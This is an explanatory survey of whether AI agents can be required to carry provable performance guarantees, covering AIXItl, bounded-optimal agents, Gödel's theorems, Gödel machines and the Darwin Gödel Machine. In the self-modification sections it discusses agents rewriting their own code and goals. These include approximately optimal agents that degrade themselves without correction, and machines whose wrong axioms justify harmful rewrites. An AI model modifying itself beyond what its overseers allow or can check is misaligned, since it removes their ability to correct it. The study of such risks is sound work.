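# Can intelligent agents be required to have provable performance guarantees?

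## What it means to demand a proof before acting

A performance guarantee is a proved statement about how well an agent will do, such as that its errors will stay below some number or that the reward it collects will not fall under a stated level. Since the 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence have also designed agents that act only when they have a proof that an action, or the whole rule behind it, is good. Whether an agent should work that way depends on three questions: whether the rule is good, whether a proof of this exists, and whether anyone, including the agent, can find the proof in time to act. A good rule may have no such proof, or the proof may be far too long to find. Distinguishing these questions requires some terms from the theory of agents and some from logic.

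### Agents, policies and value

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history, and it can usually be thought of as a program. The environment may also be a program, or a probability distribution over observations and rewards.

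Since rewards arrive one after another, comparing policies takes some way of adding them up. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, keep every reward between 0 and 1 and multiply the reward at step t by a discount weight γₜ, where the weights have a finite sum. The value of a policy in an environment is then the expected size of

(γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …) / (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …),

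which also lies between 0 and 1. It follows that if two policies agree for the first k steps, their values differ by at most the share of the total weight that falls after step k. When each weight is nine tenths of the one before, that share is 0.9 to the power k, or about half of one percent after fifty steps.

If an agent knows its environment completely and runs for a fixed number of cycles, one can check each of its finitely many possible policies and keep the one that earns the most reward. Hutter remarks that assuming a known environment makes the problem trivial. The exhaustive search also proves that the chosen policy is best, but nobody could finish it unless the agent ran for very few cycles.

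An agent that does not know its environment has to allow for many possible ones. A common approach starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. Changing the programming language changes these figures by at most a constant. A universal prior gives a positive weight to every environment in a very broad class. In its best-known form, an environment of complexity K gets the weight 2 to the power −K, so each extra bit of program halves the weight. The agent can then judge a policy by the weighted average of its value over all these environments.

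### What a formal system can and cannot prove

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as a set of axioms with rules of inference, both specified precisely enough that a machine can check whether a sequence of formulas is a proof. The usual example is the set theory ZFC, which suffices for all ordinary mathematics. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so an agent that acts on proofs in a system F relies on F being consistent.

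In 1931, Kurt Gödel published two theorems on the limits of formal systems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. The first is that any consistent formal system capable of a modest amount of arithmetic has statements in its own language that it can neither prove nor refute. The second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

Both theorems concern what a particular system can prove. If a statement that F cannot prove is added to F as an axiom, the larger system proves it in one line, but that system, if consistent, has other statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Some weaker theories have no such statements. For example, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and a mechanical method can settle every question in it. A demand for proof is therefore a demand for proof in a particular system, and how hard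 it is to meet depends on the system.

Kolmogorov complexity provides a second source of unprovable truths. *Why the Concept of Computational Complexity is Hard for Verifiable Mathematics* (Hromkovič, 2015) presents Gregory Chaitin's theorem that, for every n beyond some fixed number, the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity at least n. Suppose it could do so for arbitrarily large n. A short program could then take n, search all proofs in order for one ending in "the complexity of w is at least n", and print w. The program's length would be a constant plus the roughly log₂ n bits needed to write n. For large n this is much less than n, so w would have a short description and the proved statement would be false. Yet all but finitely many strings do have complexity at least n, since only finitely many programs are shorter than n bits.

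### Four demands that sound alike

People who ask for a "provably good" agent may mean different things. The narrowest request is for a proof that one action, given the history so far, leads to at least as much value as any alternative, or to at least some fixed amount. Such a proof has to assume something about what the agent will do afterwards, because the value of an action depends on the actions that follow it.

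A lower bound on value applies to the whole policy. For example, it might guarantee that the policy's value is at least 0.8 in a given environment, or on average over a given mixture of environments. It doesn't guarantee that any particular action is good, so a policy that satisfies the bound may still take many poor actions.

Learning bounds concern how fast a method improves, and they usually hold across a whole class of environments. The standard example is Ray Solomonoff's predictor, which uses a universal prior to forecast the next bit of a sequence. Leike and Hutter report that on any computable binary sequence, its number of errors is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. This holds even if nobody knows the sequence. But nobody can compute the complexity in general, so the user never learns when the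 errors are over, and if the shortest program is longer than m bits, the theorem does not rule out m errors. Bounds on regret, the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy for the true environment, are also learning bounds.

Statistical bounds are another kind of guarantee, and they hold with high probability. Suppose a tester runs a policy for 1,000 independent episodes, scores each between 0 and 1, and finds an average of 0.90. By Hoeffding's inequality, the tester can claim that the true expected score is at least 0.85, using a method that produces false claims at most 1% of the time. Because the theorem is about the testing method, it gives only a well-supported estimate for this particular policy. That estimate no longer holds if the episodes were not independent or if the policy later meets conditions unlike those of the test.

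### A good policy that its formal system cannot prove good

A policy can be good without being provably good, as a small example shows. The environment has two actions, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. A policy called Searcher uses a formal system F, such as ZFC, and a fixed mechanical order for listing F's proofs. At step k, Searcher writes out the first k proofs. If any of them proves 0 = 1, it takes the action with reward 0. Otherwise, it takes the action with reward 1.

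Each step takes a finite amount of work, so Searcher is an ordinary program, though a slow one. If F is consistent, no proof of 0 = 1 exists, so every search fails and Searcher always takes the rewarded action, which gives it a value of 1, the highest possible.

F cannot prove that Searcher takes the paying action at every step. F does prove, from Searcher's code, that Searcher takes the paying action at step k exactly when none of the first k proofs in the list ends in a contradiction. If F also proved that Searcher takes the paying action at every step, it would follow in F that no proof in the list ends in a contradiction. F would then have proved its own consistency, which a consistent F cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

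The program in the example need not be large. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gives a Turing machine (a minimal model of a computer, whose size is measured in states) with 7,910 states. ZFC cannot prove that this machine runs forever, provided a somewhat stronger theory is consistent. The machine tests a combinatorial statement by Harvey Friedman instead of listing proofs, and it depends on a result of his that has no published proof. Machines that search directly for a contradiction are smaller. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) reports one with 748 states, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a record of 215.

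How much F can prove about Searcher depends on the guarantee required. F can prove that Searcher acts well at any particular step, such as step 1,000, by carrying out the computation. Fritz (2018), in *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras*, makes the same point about the sentences "no contradiction among the first n consequences", each of which F proves separately although it cannot prove the generalisation. With discounting, F can check the first fifty steps and conclude that Searcher's value is at least 0.99, and it can prove any bound below 1 by checking more steps. If policies are judged instead by their long-run average reward, F cannot prove any positive bound. A contradiction, once found, stays on the list, so Searcher would act badly from then on and its average would be 0. A proof that the average is above 0 would therefore again yield F's consistency. F also cannot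 prove that Searcher satisfies a safety rule that forbids the bad action at every step.

Fritz points out that ruling out a proof in F that Searcher will fail requires a stronger assumption than F's consistency. Some consistent systems prove their own inconsistency, and such a system would also prove that Searcher eventually takes the bad action, even though Searcher never does.

The whole program of a second policy, Plain, is "take the paying action". That Plain always acts well can be proved in F in a line or two. Yet if F is consistent, Plain and Searcher choose the same action after every history, so no test of their behaviour, statistical or otherwise, can tell them apart. In the terms of *Programs as Diagrams* (2022), programs that compute the same function are different intensional descriptions of one extensional object. A policy's value depends only on the function, but a proof has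 to start from a description, so it can succeed for one program and fail for another that computes the same function.

A slight change in a policy's wording can determine whether F can prove the policy safe. Suppose a third policy ignores any proof of 0 = 1 that comes after a proof of 0 ≠ 1. Since a proof of 0 ≠ 1 appears early in the list, only the few proofs before it matter, and checking them is enough for F to prove that the third policy never takes the bad action. J. Barkley Rosser introduced this trick in 1936, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to show that whether F can prove its "consistency" depends on how consistency is written down.

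Searcher is a contrived program, but every program has an unprovable twin. *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties* (Case and Ralston, 2016) shows that for any program p and any theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic and proves no arithmetical falsehoods, some program q computes the same function as p, but T cannot prove the two equivalent. The program q is longer and slower than p only by small constant factors. It is an if-then-else with p as the else-branch, and its condition is a bounded search for a proof in T that q and p are equivalent. If the search ever succeeded, q would behave differently from p, and T would have proved a falsehood. Anyone who follows this argument can see that the search never succeeds, but T cannot prove it. Hromkovič used a similar branching program to obtain infinitely many algorithms that run in polynomial time but have no proof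 that they do. These results are closely related to Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide a nontrivial behavioural property for all programs.

A demand for proof can exclude correct programs. In a thesis on what formal systems can prove about the complexity of algorithms, Akerlind requires a proof that any other algorithm is equivalent to the one defining a function before it may be used to calculate that function. Akerlind finds that, for many natural questions, what can be proved falls well short of what is true.

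A designer can fairly reply that Searcher is a silly way of writing Plain and should be replaced by it. This works whenever the good behaviour has some description that comes with a proof and the designer can find it. Rewriting the program does not get around Legg's 2006 theorem that a formal system cannot prove sufficiently powerful predictors to be powerful. An agent that reasons about its own proofs faces a further obstacle, Löb's theorem. In other cases, nobody knows what to rewrite. An example is a policy that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and acts badly once it finds one. A 25-state Turing machine can carry out that search, according to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. Whether this policy always acts well is an open problem, and so is whether ZFC contains a proof that it does, let alone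 one that an agent could find in time.

Proofs are still desirable because some mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the first action determines whether the agent receives reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever. The bad branch is a trap, a situation that permanently lowers the reward the agent can still obtain, and an agent that learns by trial and error may enter it before learning anything. A proof about the first action would have kept the agent out. The drawback of requiring proofs appears when an agent that picks the policy with the highest proved long-run average must choose between Searcher and a mediocre policy that earns 0.6 at every step. F proves an average of 0.6 for the mediocre policy and nothing above 0 for Searcher, so the agent chooses the mediocre policy. If F is consistent, Searcher would never fail, and the agent gives up 0.4 at every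 step forever by avoiding it.

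## 1995 to 2007: Bounded-optimal agents and AIXItl, the first agents defined by proofs

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proved in advance that certain simple agent programs were the best their machines could run. A few years later, Hutter designed AIXItl, an agent that searches for proofs itself and uses them to decide which policy to follow.

### The best program for a given machine

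Russell and Subramanian objected to defining a rational agent as one that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, because the moment to act has usually passed by the time the agent works out which action that is. They noted that a chess program that searches for the best move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They proposed judging whole programs on a particular machine instead of single actions.

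Let M be a machine and E a class of environments, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility when M runs program l in an environment from E. A program is bounded-optimal if it equals

argmax V(l, M, E), where l ranges over all programs that M can run.

In other words, no other program for that machine has a higher expected utility. The utility depends on when the program takes each action, so it gets no credit for a perfect chess move made after its clock has run out.

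If the machine's memory is finite, a best program always exists. Russell and Subramanian's example is tournament chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2²⁶ bits, which can represent 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, and at least one of them must have the highest expected score against a given population of grandmasters. Nobody knows which one, and comparing them all is infeasible because the number of programs has about 20 million digits.

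To prove anything, they needed a much smaller problem, so they chose a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. Its program is a list of recognisers, such as neural networks, each with a known running time and a known average accuracy. The machine runs them in order until the next letter arrives, then sorts the current letter using the answer from the most accurate recogniser that has finished.

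If the time between letters is fixed, the best program is the most accurate recogniser that finishes in time. Random arrivals make the choice harder. Suppose three recognisers take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have accuracies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The 7-second recogniser has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so running it alone gives an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Running the 2-second recogniser and then the 5-second one gives an accuracy of 0.2 if the letter arrives between seconds 2 and 7, and 0.5 if it arrives later, for an expected accuracy of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. The 5-second recogniser alone also achieves 0.25, and no other sequence does better.

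Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm and prove that it finds the best list for any distribution of arrival times. The algorithm fills in a table of the best list ending with each recogniser at each possible time. In a simulation with 40 networks, the best list did about 7% better than the best single network at the most productive letter rate, on the same hardware.

This proof assumes the accuracies are known. A further theorem covers the case where the designer has to learn the recognisers and estimate their accuracies from examples. With high probability, the resulting program falls short of the best one by at most ε + 2ε_q, where ε is the error in learning the recognisers and ε_q is the error in estimating their accuracies.

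Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, in all sufficiently complex environments, it does at least as well on a machine some fixed number of times faster as any other program does on the original machine. One program can meet this standard for every pattern of deadlines by running the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best one for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. In the example with three recognisers, a machine four times as fast is enough.

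Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they treated only very simple agents, and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when there are many more programs to choose from. Unlike AIXItl, whose behavior depends on which proofs it finds, the mail sorter never handles a proof. Its designer could have installed the same program without finding a proof, but would have lost the assurance it gave.

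### How AIXItl uses proofs

Hutter started from AIXI, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward under a universal prior. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, because the prior covers every possible environment program, including those that run forever without producing output. AIXItl is a computable substitute that considers only policies whose programs have at most l bits and take at most t steps per cycle.

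Hutter rejects the shortcut of restricting the prior to short, fast environment programs and then searching through all possible futures, because it guarantees only that the agent will beat other brute-force searchers with the time limit t. In chess, for example, a brute-force player with a reasonable time limit plays very poorly.

AIXItl instead runs all the policies side by side and follows the most promising one. Ideally, it would rank them by expected reward under the universal prior, but nobody can compute that number either. Each program therefore outputs a rating w along with its action, as an estimate of the reward it would earn from then on. Since a bad program could output an enormous rating, Hutter admits a program p only with a proof of the statement VA(p), for "valid approximation":

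in every cycle k and after every history, wₖ ≤ Vₖ(p).

Here Vₖ(p) is the reward p would earn from cycle k on, averaged over all environments consistent with the history and weighted by the universal prior. So VA(p) means that p's rating of itself never exceeds Vₖ(p). Hutter does not rescale the weights to add up to 1, so the ratings are for comparing policies, not forecasting actual reward.

The agent works as follows:

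1. Write out every string of l_P bits, check whether it is a proof of VA(p) for some program p, and keep each p that has one.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Run the remaining programs on the history so far. If a program has not answered after t steps, stop it and set its rating to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating.
5. Receive the next observation and reward, and go back to step 3.

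Hutter's Theorem 14 applies to any program p that stays within the limits l and t and for which VA(p) has a proof of at most l_P bits. It shows that in every cycle and after every history, AIXItl acts on a rating at least as high as p's. In this sense, Hutter calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p. The setup in steps 1 and 2 takes time of order l_P² · 2^(l_P), and each later cycle takes time of order 2^l · t.

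With l_P = 100, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings to check. Each check takes around 100² steps, so the total is about 10³⁴ steps, ignoring constant factors. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 400 million years. With l = 20, there are about a million programs to run in each cycle. If each program may take a million steps, the same computer finishes a cycle in only about a microsecond.

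Even these figures understate how much computation the method needs, because a proof of VA(p) has to contain p itself, and 100 bits is only about twelve characters of text. At 1,000 bits, which is still only a few lines, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings.

### What the proofs guarantee

A valid rating is a lower bound on an average over all computable environments, so it may be a poor guide to how well the agent will do in its own environment. At the start, an environment of complexity 50 has a weight of about one in 10¹⁵. A policy could earn nothing there and still have almost the highest possible average. As the history grows, the average excludes environments that contradict it, but Theorem 14 gives no bound on how soon this helps. Hutter calls proving such value bounds, even for AIXI, the major open theoretical challenge.

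VA(p) does not exclude bad policies either. Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative, so a rating of 0 is never too high, and any policy can qualify by always rating itself 0. He uses this to make VA(p) easy to prove: a program can check its own rating in each cycle and rate itself 0 whenever the check fails. The proofs therefore only rule out exaggerated ratings, and selecting good policies depends on how high a rating each policy can justify.

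Suppose that three policies are available, with values and ratings on a common scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Value under the universal prior | Rating it outputs | Proof of VA within l_P bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | no |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | yes |

AIXItl discards A during setup, even though A's rating is correct. It then follows C, because 0.45 is higher than 0.30. If C stays in control, the agent's expected value is 0.50, when it could have been 0.95. B loses even though it has a proof, because the proof supports only a low rating. A version of A that always rates itself 0 would pass setup but then lose to both B and C. If the shortest proof of VA(A) has 140 bits, raising l_P from 100 to 140 would admit the original A, but AIXItl would have to check about a trillion times as many strings. If no proof exists, no value of l_P will admit the original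 A.

AIXItl can also earn less than the rating of the policy it chose, even when all the ratings are valid. A rating assumes that the same policy stays in control, but AIXItl compares ratings again in every cycle and may drop a policy whose rating has fallen below another's. A policy's rating can fall without the policy becoming worse, so the switch can leave the agent with less than the first rating. Hutter raises a related concern, that programs have to continue strategies begun by others. In chess, for example, it is hard to take over another player's game halfway through, and better to change players between games.

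### Hutter's limitations and his reply

Hutter recognises the problem that the example illustrates. He writes that VA(p) may be true but unprovable, or may have only proofs longer than l_P, and that a policy may produce good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to justify them with a high rating.

He doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a policy could produce good actions without any process of justification. More importantly, he concedes that the justification may not translate into an estimate of expected reward. A chess player, for example, can often give a sound reason for a move, such as that it protects the king, without knowing how to turn that reason into a lower bound on reward averaged over all computable environments.

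Hutter replies that, with unlimited time, a program can approximate the best possible value under the universal prior from below by running more and more environment programs for longer and longer. Let pᵢ be the program that does this for i steps, outputs the bound it has reached as its rating, and takes the corresponding action. According to Hutter, VA(pᵢ) is provable for every i, and as i grows, the ratings approach the best possible value in every cycle and after every history.

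In the example, the best possible value is at least 0.95, because A achieves it. Some pᵢ would therefore be rated above 0.45 and displace C, and a later one would be rated above 0.90, provided l, t and l_P are large enough to admit them. This works because a finite computation can establish any true lower bound below the best value, and a formal system can verify that computation. By contrast, no finite computation could establish Searcher's long-run average.

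So there are provable policies close to the best one, even if the best policy anyone has written down is not provable. The remaining difficulty is time, as Hutter says this kind of convergence is extremely slow and has no direct practical use. He also says that AIXItl is inferior to human thinking only in the computation time it needs, not in the quality of its outputs. That is fair if AIXItl's limits can grow without end, but with fixed limits, as in the example, the quality suffers too.

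Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge "in some sense" to AIXI's as the limits grow, but he did not prove it, and a later result gives reason for caution. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that, with an infinite horizon and Hutter's original definition of value, AIXI is not limit computable for at least some choices of the universal machine, and neither are agents that come close to it in value. A quantity is limit computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that converges to it, even if nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

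Near-optimal agents are limit computable if their lifetime is finite, or if value is defined recursively, from one step to the next. This result does not undermine the sequence of provable policies, because that sequence uses a finite horizon in each cycle and only approaches the best value. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends an alternative called reflective AIXI, a variant with a randomised algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a preliminary answer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. Neither claim includes a useful bound on how much computation a good action takes.

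### Running only programs proved correct

Requiring a proof does less harm when a correct program is already available. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts with a correct but possibly slow program p* and looks for faster programs that solve the same problem. His algorithm divides its computing time among three processes. The first uses 10% of the time to go through all proofs in order and list every program p that provably always gives the same output as p* and runs in less time than some bound t_p. The second uses another 10% to compute these bounds for the current input x. The third uses the remaining 80% to run the program with the lowest bound found so far, in periods that double in length until a program finishes. It runs p* itself until the search finds a program with a lower bound.

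For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time needed to compute t_p(x)) + c_p,

where d_p and c_p do not depend on the input. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a known faster one takes a multiple of n^2.81. Nobody knew whether a method existed that needs only a multiple of n² log n steps. If one does, and has the required proofs, then Hutter's algorithm is already at most about five times slower on large enough matrices, even though nobody has found the method.

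The phrase "large enough" leaves out most of the computing time, which comes from the constant c_p. This constant is 40 · 2^(L+1) times a term of order L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a 100-bit proof, c_p is about 10³⁶ steps. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" and suggests that better theorem provers could reduce them. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, claims a simpler algorithm that takes at most t_p(x) times a factor of order L².

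Leonid Levin's older universal search runs all programs at once and checks their answers, so it is useful only where checking is quick, as in factoring a number. In Hutter's algorithm, a proof that p is equivalent to p* makes such checks unnecessary. The algorithm uses only programs with proofs, and its guarantee does not cover the speed of any others. The guarantee is therefore consistent with Manuel Blum's theorem that for some problems there is always a faster program.

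The 2002 algorithm requires a stronger proof than AIXItl does, since equivalence to p* ensures the right output on every input, while VA(p) ensures only that a rating is not too high. But if a fast program has no proof, the 2002 algorithm still returns the right answer, only later. A missing proof can leave AIXItl following a mediocre policy, because it has no policy already known to be good to fall back on.

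Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the algorithm cannot be proved correct in the formal system it uses. Such a proof would establish the system's consistency, which, by Gödel's second theorem, the system cannot prove. The algorithm could therefore never add itself to its list of approved programs, although anyone who trusts the formal system can see that the algorithm's answers are right.

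### Computing the values directly

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) makes AIXI computable without searching for proofs. Katayama's agent, UCAI, models environments in a programming language in which every program is certain to finish, such as a typed lambda calculus. This removes the main reason AIXI's values can't be computed. There are still infinitely many environment programs, but the longer ones have such small weights that they affect only the later digits of the total. In his first theorem, Katayama proves that UCAI can compute the value of every action to any desired precision.

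A program that compares the values of two actions digit by digit will still run forever if the values are exactly equal. Katayama therefore lowers the weight of each environment program by a tiny random amount, for example less than one part in 2⁶⁴. He proves in his second theorem that the agent then reaches a decision in finite time with probability 1. If the agent has to act by a deadline, it can choose using the digits it has computed so far.

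UCAI does not need a separate proof for each policy because its environment programs are written in a language that guarantees they all finish. This limits UCAI to a smaller class of environments than AIXI's. Katayama considers the limit harmless because it would be unreasonable to expect the world to complete an arbitrary computation within a single time step.

Katayama argues that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl because UCAI does not limit the length of environment programs. But he describes l and t as limits on environment programs, whereas in Hutter's algorithm they apply to policies, and he does not discuss the proof search. His comparison therefore does not establish which agent would act better with the same computing time. UCAI must simulate many environments in every cycle, and Katayama says the time it saves by skipping unnecessary ones is unpredictable.

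## From 2003: The Gödel machine, and successors that replaced its proofs with tests

Hutter's AIXItl can change the policy it follows, but not its slow proof search. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program without that restriction. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof search, once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Several later systems share the name and also rewrite themselves, but use tests instead of proofs to decide which rewrites to keep.

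### How a Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

A Gödel machine starts with a program p that has two parts. One part interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, even AIXItl. The other part searches for proofs. Both run on the same hardware for a lifetime of T steps. In the standard version, the utility u is the expected total reward from the current step until T. Searching for proofs uses up some of those steps, so u accounts for the time spent searching.

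The designer writes the axioms for these proofs into p. The axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what p itself contains, which rewards and costs go with which inputs and actions, and how these add up to u. They also include whatever the designer knows about the environment, which may be a complete description or only that some computable probability distribution generates the inputs. The rest are standard axioms for arithmetic and probability. The program p can contain its own text without circularity because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

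A Gödel machine searches for proofs by running short programs, called proof techniques, that write them, whereas AIXItl checks every string. Each technique w has a probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique with a probability of at least 2^(−i) for up to 2^i · P(w) steps. If w needs f steps to write its proof, the search finds that proof within a constant multiple of f / P(w) steps. The multiplier 1/P(w) is about a trillion for a technique of ten instructions drawn from a set of 16.

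A technique can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, a correct inference or a dated record of what the machine's memory contains, so it cannot produce an invalid proof. These records let the machine use what it has observed since it started.

Along with the proof, a technique writes a candidate program to replace p. The machine runs this candidate only after proving the target theorem:

u(switch to the candidate at time t₁) > u(keep running p at time t₁).

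The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching take time. The machine only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a proof-search subroutine is worth the few steps the change takes.

### Why a proved switch is optimal relative to the axioms

The right-hand side of the target theorem covers everything that would happen if p kept running, including the rewrites its searcher would find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, a proved switch is "globally optimal", meaning it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

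Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.5 per step. It considers a rewrite that earns 0.6 per step but deletes the proof searcher. If it kept its current program, it would find a rewrite worth 0.9 per step after another n steps. Switching now earns 600, while waiting earns 0.5n + 0.9(1,000 − n), or 900 − 0.4n, so switching is better only if n is more than 750. If n is 500, waiting earns 700. The target theorem, that switching now is better than waiting, is then false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. A rewrite that earns 0.6 per step but leaves the search running would earn 750, and the machine could adopt it if it found a proof. Schmidhuber expects that limited rewrites will often be easier to justify than total ones.

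The same comparison protects the machine's goals, because the machine can replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber also argues that a proof of a target theorem covers all later rewrites that the switch makes possible, so the machine needs no separate proof about how it will improve its ability to improve. The proof of the target theorem may therefore have to show that the successor's own proofs will be reliable, which leads to the problem of self-trust that researchers took up from 2013.

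A rewrite is "globally optimal" only in comparison with what p would otherwise go on to do. If p has a poor searcher, waiting is worth little and a mediocre rewrite can pass. The result also depends on axioms that describe the environment correctly, because a machine that relies on consistent but wrong axioms may prove that a harmful switch is beneficial.

### Improvements without a proof

Schmidhuber concedes that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". A real machine must also ignore improvements it cannot prove within its limits on time and memory. Some environments and utility functions make it impossible to prove any target theorem.

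He thinks this should not worry anyone, since humans could not do much without a proof either. But people often adopt programs that have only passed tests, and the Gödel machine's own initial program needs no proof. A Gödel machine choosing between the unprovable Searcher and the mediocre policy by long-run average reward would keep Searcher if its designer had installed it, provided the machine's axioms are true, but would never switch to Searcher from the mediocre policy.

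Schmidhuber's stronger reply is that undecidability results such as Rice's theorem concern infinitely many cases, while a machine with a limited lifetime faces only a limited number of events. He also gives an example with a short proof, in which a machine starts with AIXItl as its policy in an environment that rewards every press of a lever. AIXItl's setup phase earns no reward and can take longer than the machine's lifetime, so a proof of a few lines shows that the machine should stop the setup and start pressing the lever.

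Schmidhuber's paper does not report a working machine. It ends by asking which useful theorems a designer should supply as axioms so that the proof searcher does not have to prove them from scratch. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) surveyed self-improving systems and concluded that practical ones had replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates or benchmark tests. They found no deployed system that had convincingly improved its own ability to improve. They also claim to prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a rewrite is an improvement.

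### How nearly optimal agents can deteriorate

An agent that rewrites itself without proofs may be unsafe even if it almost always chooses well. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that the option to self-modify does no harm to an agent that maximises expected utility perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak found in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) that it can harm an agent that is only approximately optimal.

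In their model, the agent chooses an action at each step and also the policy it will use at the next step. It receives a utility between 0 and 1 per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so the most it can expect from any point on is 1/(1 − γ). An ε-optimiser is an agent whose choice is worth at most ε less than the best one available. If the agent is an ε-optimiser at the start, then by step t its modified policy can be expected to fall short of its original policy by as much as

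min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The bound grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss of δ at step t reduces the value at the start by only γ^(t−1) · δ, so an agent that tolerates a small error now may accept a large loss later. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10. An agent with ε = 0.01 is within a thousandth of that maximum at the start, but by step 67 it could have modified itself so that it earns nothing. Tětek and colleagues show that the worst case comes within a factor of γ of the bound.

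Agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong information do not deteriorate in this way. If their utility function is off by at most 0.001 per step and γ = 0.9, for example, they lose at most 0.02, however long they run. They may choose the wrong thing, but they never adopt a policy that looks worse to them.

These are worst-case results for an agent that can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects. Anyone who cares only about the discounted total loses at most ε. The danger arises when the designer cares about the distant future and uses discounting only to make planning easier.

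Requiring a proof of the target theorem removes the tolerance ε, but it protects later rewards only as much as they count in u. Schmidhuber's standard utility adds up rewards without discounting. If the designer used a discount factor of γ = 0.9 instead, a loss of 10 in value 66 steps later would count for less than 0.01 at the time of the switch. A machine could then correctly prove that it should accept a rewrite that causes this loss but gains 0.02 now, as long as further search would not find anything better.

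### The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests the changes on a benchmark instead of proving that they help. It changes the program around its language model, such as its tools for editing files, but not the model itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites its reported improvement from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks from real software projects.

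The system keeps an archive of agents, so a new version does not have to replace its parent. According to He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, it chooses parents at random with a weight of

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c),

where s is the agent's score, c is its number of children, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 20% if neither has children. After four children, it is only about twice as likely, which gives weaker agents a chance to produce a useful variant.

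A separate language model usually reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement, which the parent implements in its own code. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on 60 if the agent does well enough, and tests the strongest agents on 200.

He examined the public logs to check whether the agents were fixing the failures they had been shown. Of 145 modifications, 12 fixed the task that prompted them, fewer than the 16.4 expected if the choice of task made no difference. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical modification fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six, and the average change in score was only 1.1 percentage points.

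The archive may explain how such modifications produced a large gain. In a version without the archive, where each working agent replaced its parent, the best score in 80 iterations was 23.3%. He then simulated the main run with modifications that had an average effect of zero but varied as much as the real ones. Selecting among them produced a median best score of 51%, close to the 50% observed. The gain can still be real, since some random changes help and the archive preserves them. But the simulation's settings came from the same runs, so it shows only that selection could have been enough to produce the gain.

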